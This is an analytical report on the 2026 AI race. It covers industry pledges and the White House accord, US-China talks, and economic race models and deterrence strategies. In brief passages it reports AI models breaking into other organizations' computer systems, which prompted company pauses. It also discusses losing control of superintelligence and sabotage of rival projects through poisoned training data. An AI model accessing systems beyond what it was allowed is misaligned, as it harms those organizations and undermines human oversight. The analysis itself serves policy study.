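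On 21 September OpenAI also published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for shared national and international rules, including common measurements and incident reports. But the first of the three goals OpenAI listed in it began with building an automated AI researcher, which would speed up AI development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

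The companies had few deadlines until 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. None of the commitments the White House listed limits how quickly a company may train a stronger model.

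The external auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, though an auditor may have far less access than an employee. Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for the accord, stressing the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The magazine also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. The incidents had damaged public confidence, and the year's warnings had presumably done some damage too, so the warnings may have contributed indirectly to the accord.

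### The dialogue with China

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. The two countries had already agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, months before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, so the talks announced in September did not originate as a response to them. The former American officials whom Chow (2026) interviewed in July for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Governments can therefore want a dialogue to help them compete as well as to reduce the danger.

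China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described narrower aims before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November. The two sides would share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

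Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. The agreement goes further than the one between Biden and Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either military is keeping to it. Neither country has agreed to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any regulation that would "stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but also said that "we have to watch it".

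### The statements of November

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to it. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than themselves. In a second message, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he cited two things Meta had done before his warning, delaying its Muse model for months and signing the accord, as evidence that it took safety seriously.

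Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Her demand is the clearest response to Wang, though it is not itself a policy measure. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang had said nothing about Meta slowing down or governments forcing it to.

On the same Sunday, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers commit to limits on their models' capabilities and raise those limits only when researchers get better at understanding and monitoring the models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Models with lower perplexity predict better and are generally more capable. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare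 and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

Anthropic took the most concrete step on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work fell short. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unlike the August and September pauses, it therefore has no obvious cause other than the argument he had been making since his first essay. Because Amodei both gave the warning and leads Anthropic, the delay is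 weak evidence about whether warnings influence anyone else.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept going and the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a six-week standstill would still bring more progress than a year and a half at the old pace. Investors do not seem to have thought the delay very costly, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement.

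A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman adopted Pachocki's idea in their own post. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to say the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also rejected a race with a "sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and common standards would keep a careful company from losing ground in this way. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

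### Why the order of events proves little

New models often prompt both warnings and faster competition. The pause letter came out days after GPT-4, which also gave Google and Meta a commercial reason to hurry. If rivals then sped up, GPT-4 may have caused both the letter and the acceleration. Wang wrote days after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the claim, but it would have both impressed and alarmed competitors.

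The midterm elections may also help explain why Pachocki, Amodei and Altman made their proposals in late November. Democrats had won sweeping victories shortly before, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* predicted renewed efforts in Congress to set safety rules. Executives who expect regulation have good reason to publish the version they prefer, even if they also believe in it.

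In a few cases, the participants' own statements link a response to a warning where the dates alone cannot. Sunak responded to the extinction statement, Altman promised evaluators in reply to Amodei, and Ansari called for a pause because of Wang. Incidents, however, caused most of the actual stoppages. When asked about warnings or a slowdown, Loeffler and Trump talked about beating China. No government or company in these cases said that a warning had made it build faster, though a company that did so for that reason would be unlikely to admit it.

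Amodei's case is more informative than the timing of any announcement because he accepts both warnings and explains what follows from each. He wants to slow down because people may lose control of AI. He rejects a full pause partly because, as he wrote in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Fear of someone else's dominance did not cause Anthropic's delay, but it helps explain why he asked for a slower race rather than an end to it. Trump and Loeffler made the same argument without needing such a passage. By 2026 the race with China was so familiar in Washington that an official could respond to a warning about extinction by talking about what the winner would gain.

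## What race models predict when the prize becomes widely known

When an interviewer asked Kelly Loeffler whether AI might end humanity, she talked about the race with China. Someone who fully accepted the danger could give the same answer. Economists and AI risk researchers have built mathematical models of races in which only one competitor can win the prize but all of them suffer if something goes wrong. They use these models to work out what a competitor would do if it believed in both the prize and the danger, and how its behaviour would change if it came to think either was larger. The models are not evidence of what Loeffler or anyone else was thinking.

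### Capability, safety and the chance of disaster

Bostrom helped write an early model of this kind a year before *Superintelligence* came out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that a journal published in 2016, describes several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

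A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and the team values winning over losing at s × e. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

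More enmity and more teams make a disaster more likely. A larger μ, meaning that skill matters more in deciding who wins, makes a disaster less likely because a team gains little by skipping precautions. If skill hardly matters, no team takes any precautions.

### Information about rivals' progress

Teams behave differently once they know something about their own or each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, weak teams cut corners on safety and strong ones can be careful, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. It takes almost none when it is barely ahead and can take full precautions when it is far ahead.

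The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| What the teams know about capability | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Ignorance is always safest in their model. Public knowledge is sometimes more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer when both enmity and μ are low.

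Their result also depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better score only improves a country's chances. Public knowledge then has a benefit, because rivals who find out that they are far apart compete less. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only if a lead of 0.1 in the score gives at least about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

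They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within two years. The Americans had built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when they learned that the Soviets had four, and they had more than 1,000 by 1965. The false belief probably did speed up the race, but the Americans kept building after they knew the truth, and the example provides little evidence about whether anyone cut safety.

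All of this concerns information about who is ahead, but a dominance warning mainly gives competitors information about what the winner will get. Armstrong and colleagues cannot study the effect of that information directly, because they fix the value of success at 1.

### A larger prize

Economists often study such questions with a Tullock contest, in which spending more raises a competitor's chance of winning but never guarantees a win. The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates about AI.

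Two equal rivals spend x and y to win a prize worth V. The first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is V × x/(x + y) − x. It keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Because the rivals are equal, x = y, and each spends V/4. For a prize of 100 each spends 25, and for a prize of 1,000 each spends 250. In both cases each has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both had spent the same tiny amount.

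In this calculation, the rivals' spending depends on what they believe the prize is worth. If a warning convinces them that a prize really worth 100 is worth 1,000, each will spend 250 for an average return of 50.

Spending also depends on how many rivals believe the prize is huge. Suppose two rivals both think it is worth 100 until a warning convinces one of them that it is worth 1,000, and each knows what the other thinks. The convinced rival then spends about 83, and it has little reason to spend more while the other still values the prize at 100. The other is outmatched and cuts its spending to about 8, so the total rises only from 50 to 91. When the second rival is convinced too, the total jumps to 500.

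Warnings about dominance can increase spending in two other ways. If the winner gains 1,000 and will rule the loser, and each side values avoiding that rule at another 1,000, the difference between winning and losing is 2,000 and each side spends 500. On average, each ends up 500 worse off than if neither had competed, so fear can drive this race without any ambition. The warnings also suggest that a small lead may be enough to win, as Bostrom argued for a fast takeoff. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each side's spending, a small lead matters more, and each side spends 500 on a prize of 1,000 even if the loser suffers no harm beyond missing the prize.

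### A danger that both sides share

Now suppose that if any side races for the prize of 1,000, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each side loses 2,000, whoever wins. A side that races alone needs to spend almost nothing.

| Chance of disaster, p | Each side's spending if both race | Each side's result if both race | Result of abstaining while the rival races | Result of racing alone | Result if both abstain |
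|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | +250 | 0 | +1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 225 | +25 | −200 | +700 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 175 | −425 | −600 | +100 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 150 | −650 | −800 | −200 | 0 |

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, each side's spending falls only from 225 to 175, while its expected result falls from +25 to −425. Spending falls only because a disaster would leave no prize to collect. Each side would still spend 175 at p = 0.3 if the disaster cost 200,000, because its spending affects who wins but not whether the disaster happens.

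News of a shared danger therefore barely weakens the incentive to race alone, but it can make a joint stop far more attractive. When p is 10 per cent, each side slightly prefers the race to a joint stop. Above about 11 per cent, both would rather stop together, and at 30 per cent each would gain 425 by doing so. But at 30 per cent a side that secretly kept racing would still gain 100, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Once p is above one third, neither side wants to race alone, and each needs only to trust that the other will stop. Governments face a similar problem of trust over AI.

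Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model of when to deploy AGI. The harm from a disaster appears in the payoffs of both the leader and the follower, so it cancels out of the decision to go first. He calls the conditions under which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse. His model assumes that the race is already under way and that the second to deploy gets almost nothing. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the competitors have not yet started and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

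Tan goes too far when he also concludes that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence, will not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work in August 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Each company faced blame and possible lawsuits for what its own models had done, and harm that falls only on the responsible company does not cancel out. Tan himself recommends making developers liable for unsafe deployment. He also recommends sharing the prize, as Bostrom did when he suggested that firms promise to give away their largest profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines such promises using the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner of the contest with no disaster had to give the loser a quarter of the 1,000, each side would spend 125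 instead of 250.

Having many competitors can also push firms to race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which all of them do this. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same firms may sincerely want common rules, since these would reduce the pressure on all of them. That would be a reason for Amodei to ask the whole industry to slow down while refusing to slow down much on his own.

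### When competitors can change the danger

The contest model's most doubtful assumption is that the chance of disaster is fixed. A laboratory's precautions presumably affect whether its AI causes harm. If so, a warning about danger can restrain even a competitor acting alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* defines enmity as the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If losing is worth 0 and a disaster −2,000, enmity is about 0.05 for a prize of 100 and 0.33 for a prize of 1,000. With two teams that know nothing about capability, and μ = 0.5, the larger prize raises the chance of disaster from zero to 25 per cent. If the teams then learn that a disaster would be worth −10,000, enmity falls to 0.09 and the risk returns to zero. Learning of the danger lowers the risk here because a team that takes precautions makes its own victory safer.

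Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, combines a Tullock contest, in which stronger technology is more likely to win, with a danger that depends on the least careful competitor. Looser restrictions make a competitor's technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. In one example, where the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, two rivals accept about a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. They accept 33 per cent if the prize becomes ten times larger, and 42 per cent if the prize stays the same size but the strongest technology becomes much more likely to win. These are the safest outcomes that the rivals can sustain. Complete recklessness is always possible too, because a competitor gains nothing from being careful when someone else is not.

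Only the ratio between the prize and the catastrophe matters in Polborn's model, so a warning that made both seem ten times larger would not change the risk. However, everyone ends up with the restrictions that suit the competitor who most wants to win. One believer in a huge prize is therefore enough to make all of them reckless, whereas the spending contest required two. This is because an outmatched rival in the spending contest can save money by giving up, while a careful rival in Polborn's model saves nothing and faces the same catastrophe.

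Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it would be better to live as a slave of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In the model, someone with that view puts no value on winning. But Compton later accepted a chance of destroying the world of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when calculations came out slightly below that limit.

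A larger prize does not always make competitors more reckless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would lose only their future profits in a disaster. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profits from doing so exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. If everyone's profits doubled, the firms would stop at the same point, because they would also have twice as much to lose. They go further when a firm's share of the profits depends more on being ahead. In one example, firms that split the profits evenly stop after about 1.0 units of development, but they may go on to 3.5 if the leader's share grows with its lead. On these assumptions, a claim that AI will be enormously valuable does little harm unless firms are also told that the leader will take most of that value.

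Past that point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop. If detection is slow, both may carry on until disaster strikes, since a firm that stops first will fall behind before its rival notices. Both may also carry on if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Knowing that a rival has stopped can end a race, but knowing how far a rival has got increased the danger in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

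### Doubt about the danger

The two sides in the contest knew the true chance of disaster. Suppose instead that they believe it is 5 per cent when it is 30 per cent. Each then spends about 238 instead of 175, which is not a large difference. But each also expects to gain about 138 from the race, when on average it will lose about 488. Underestimating the danger therefore does harm mainly because it leaves neither side with a reason to negotiate a joint stop.

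Officials who believe in the prize but dismiss the danger, as Trump has done, are in this position. Convincing them of the danger could make them willing to discuss a joint slowdown, even if it didn't make them slow down alone.

Real people may not make such calculations. The title of one experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that falling behind can make competitors reckless.

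### Unequal rivals and additional laboratories

Rivals are rarely equal. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind will usually wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology, unless it and its rival are highly hostile. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower gives up the dangerous one. When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a weaker rival, varies the size of the winner's advantage, and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. When that advantage is smaller, a country gives up less by stopping if its rival then wins safely.

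Fear of a single winner also led people to found more laboratories, and the models differ on how much this affects the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams usually mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree, because firms that share a fixed pool of resources put more of it into speed when there are more of them. But Polborn finds that a single developer would take almost no risk and that two competitors are the worst case. In his examples, going from two competitors to five lowers the risk from 7 to about 5 per cent and from 42 to about 32 per cent, because extra recklessness is less likely to win the race for a competitor that has to beat four others. If he is right, OpenAI did more harm by becoming the first serious rival to Google and DeepMind than Anthropic or xAI did by joining later.

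### Revenue before the finish

In the contest, nobody earns anything until the race ends, but AI companies sell their models along the way. If sales cover half of what each side spends, each side will spend 500 instead of 250 to compete for the prize of 1,000, and its net cost will still be 250. Commercial income can therefore intensify a race for dominance even if nobody values the prize more highly.

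Income also gives a company something to lose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits depend on how advanced they are. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, and there is no risk while the leading firm stays within what that research can handle. The firms can race ahead of safety research or keep pace with it. When the risk from racing is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, so what happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, keeping pace is stable and racing is not. Firms restrain themselves more easily if they are patient or expect safety research to advance quickly.

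This result is more hopeful than Tan's, largely because the firms in this model can observe each other and respond at any time. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while before release, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. AI companies use their best models internally before selling them. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would help reduce this secrecy, provided that rivals learned what the evaluators saw.

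### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Only one of these models, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), is meant to show how much each cause adds to a race's speed. In it, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Each has reason to go too fast, because being first brings a larger share of the prize and because it bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. If they race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

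Gan then removes the causes one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe, but the result depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

These percentages rest on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from that scenario, and Gan sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes the laboratories race that fast. If the true chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of that pull fits the scenario. The comparison between policies depends less on the exact figures. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule,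 because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord does not change the speed of the race in this model, because it does not limit speed.

The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership. Laboratories that had never heard of a decisive strategic advantage would race in the same way if they expected enough profit from being first. Even an exact estimate of how much the prize motivated laboratories to race would therefore not show how much of that motivation came from warnings about such an advantage.

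## Deterrence and mutual restraint as alternatives to a national race

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could race to build its own, threaten to wreck the rival's project, or agree with the rival that neither will start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies mainly on the threat, while *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the agreement. Both papers start from the premise behind the case for a national project, that superintelligence might let one country dominate the rest, but they reject the project.

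### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the national project that the U.S.-China Commission proposed as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the AI, China would suffer with everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expected.

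The authors distinguish two kinds of military advantage that the project might bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would let it neutralize those weapons too, much as Aschenbrenner imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to sabotage any rival that seeks a monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation.

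The attacker would start with espionage. The authors think that spying on most AI companies would require only an undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program. Covert sabotage would come next. Insiders might tamper with the training data, or hackers might disrupt the training so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the attacker could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

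The country under attack would struggle to protect its data centres. It cannot currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make later expansion very difficult. The rival could also sabotage it during construction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" offers two precedents for preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals.

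Threats of sabotage deter only governments with something to lose, so "Superintelligence Strategy" adds a policy of nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and requiring software that disables smuggled chips. AI companies would guard their models against theft and block requests for help with weapons. The third part is competitiveness. A country would make its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's, adopt AI in its armed forces and set legal rules for AI agents. It could then stay rich and well armed without seeking a monopoly, though a rival might see its new chip factories and AI weapons as preparation for one.

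### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

A saboteur has to find an AI project before attacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and that developers are learning to spread training over many sites. Eventually nobody will need a giant data centre to surpass today's most advanced AI, so they expect deterrence to delay progress rather than stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, suggesting that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project kept to the rules. That might still work when development no longer needed so much computing in one place, but inspectors of any kind can visit only the sites they know about.

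It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a top AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Companies are approaching this point gradually, and OpenAI's automated research intern of September 2026 still worked under human direction. A rival government would have to decide how much further to let OpenAI go. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to explain in advance which steps would provoke which response. They also want inspections, like the unarmed flights over military sites that the Open Skies Treaty allowed, to distinguish destabilizing projects from consumer services.

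Deterrence works only if both governments believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and each knows that the other believes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that somebody will always have missed the message. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also make the threat of sabotage less credible.

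Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that its victims may not know they were attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong by itself, which gives hackers cover. But engineers who blame a failure on their own mistakes will try again, so the attack delays the project without discouraging anyone. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, considers the victim's side in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors summarize his chapter as arguing that a country that cannot tell who attacked it cannot rely on threats of retaliation to prevent the next attack. Covert sabotage may therefore be tempting to carry out but do little to deter a project.

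The most serious objection is that deterrence could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even countries with the best hackers have rarely used cyberattacks to do severe, targeted damage in wartime. If AI also helps companies find and fix their own security flaws, a rival may be left with only missiles. It might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced AI was being trained there. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by developing better cyberattacks and putting data centres far from cities. Bombing a remote data centre would kill fewer people, but that might make a government more willing to do it.

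Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they say either might take the risk if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat of attack would be weakest in the early stages, when sabotage would be safest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether MAIM or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war. They still think deterrence deserves study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent.

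Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that governments wanting the benefits of better AI will accept inspections in exchange for safety from sabotage. If they did, MAIM would lead to the sort of agreement that Katzke and Futerman want from the start.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They grant both assumptions without defending them, and argue that if both are true, a race would be disastrous.

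The first danger of a national race is war. If China understood that an American project would leave it defenceless, it might attack before the Americans finished. The United States could avoid an attack in three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The Americans might hide the project, but its data centres and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Chinese spies might also copy the American work, which would leave the United States with no lead. If they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

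The second danger is losing control of the AI. Rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the new system. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of, though they don't estimate the chance of that happening.

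The United States could survive both dangers and still lose its democracy. An AI powerful enough to defeat China could also allow the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it to overpower Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner trusted America's institutions to restrain whoever ran the project. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race would require speed and secrecy, which would make public oversight very hard.

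They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each most prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table compares their figures with those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who first present the case for racing as its supporters see it, then revise the figures to reflect their own objections. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

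| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | Supporters' view of racing (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | The same after objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's figures a country can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect. In the last column, racing and holding back are equally good for a country if its rival holds back, but racing is better if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back is then a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the additional benefits they expect from cooperation to break the tie.

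Much therefore depends on how badly a country would do if it raced alone. In the contest with a shared danger, racing alone became a losing choice only when the chance of disaster passed one third. Katzke and Futerman argue that war, loss of control and tyranny together make racing alone a losing choice. But tyranny would not harm the person who became the tyrant, and that person might be the one deciding whether to race. Officials who dismiss the danger would not see a trust dilemma either. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

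Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty is useless without the threat of force, because armies want the abilities it would ban. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", so they also rely partly on the fear of attack.

Katzke and Futerman also disagree with the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about inspections. Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research suggests that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology and can check it without learning other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, although AI in general would not. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical. They propose a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that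 would mark military AI, for example with watermarks or special hardware, so that outsiders could recognize it. Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger if governments build superintelligence in separate projects. So far, companies have built the most capable models and sold them to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

### The assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant some of the assumptions they find behind the case for racing, including that AGI may come soon. In their later article with Matthew Rendall, they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that forecasts have since moved earlier.

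They also accept that a hostile country with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, but deny that winning the race would make the winner safe. Controlling AGI would not stop a defeated rival from starting a war, criminals from stealing the system, or companies from handing over one decision after another until people no longer ran the economy. Solving these problems requires laws and agreements, and a race leaves less time to make them. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

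The belief that a rival is racing may become true because people act on it. Public evidence suggests that China's government has not committed to reaching superintelligence first, but an American crash programme could persuade it that it must. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government is ever certain of that.

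Supporters of racing can reply that faster progress helps safety, since researchers learn most from the latest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many safety methods are of little use to a developer who cannot stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the company can then hold the model back. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

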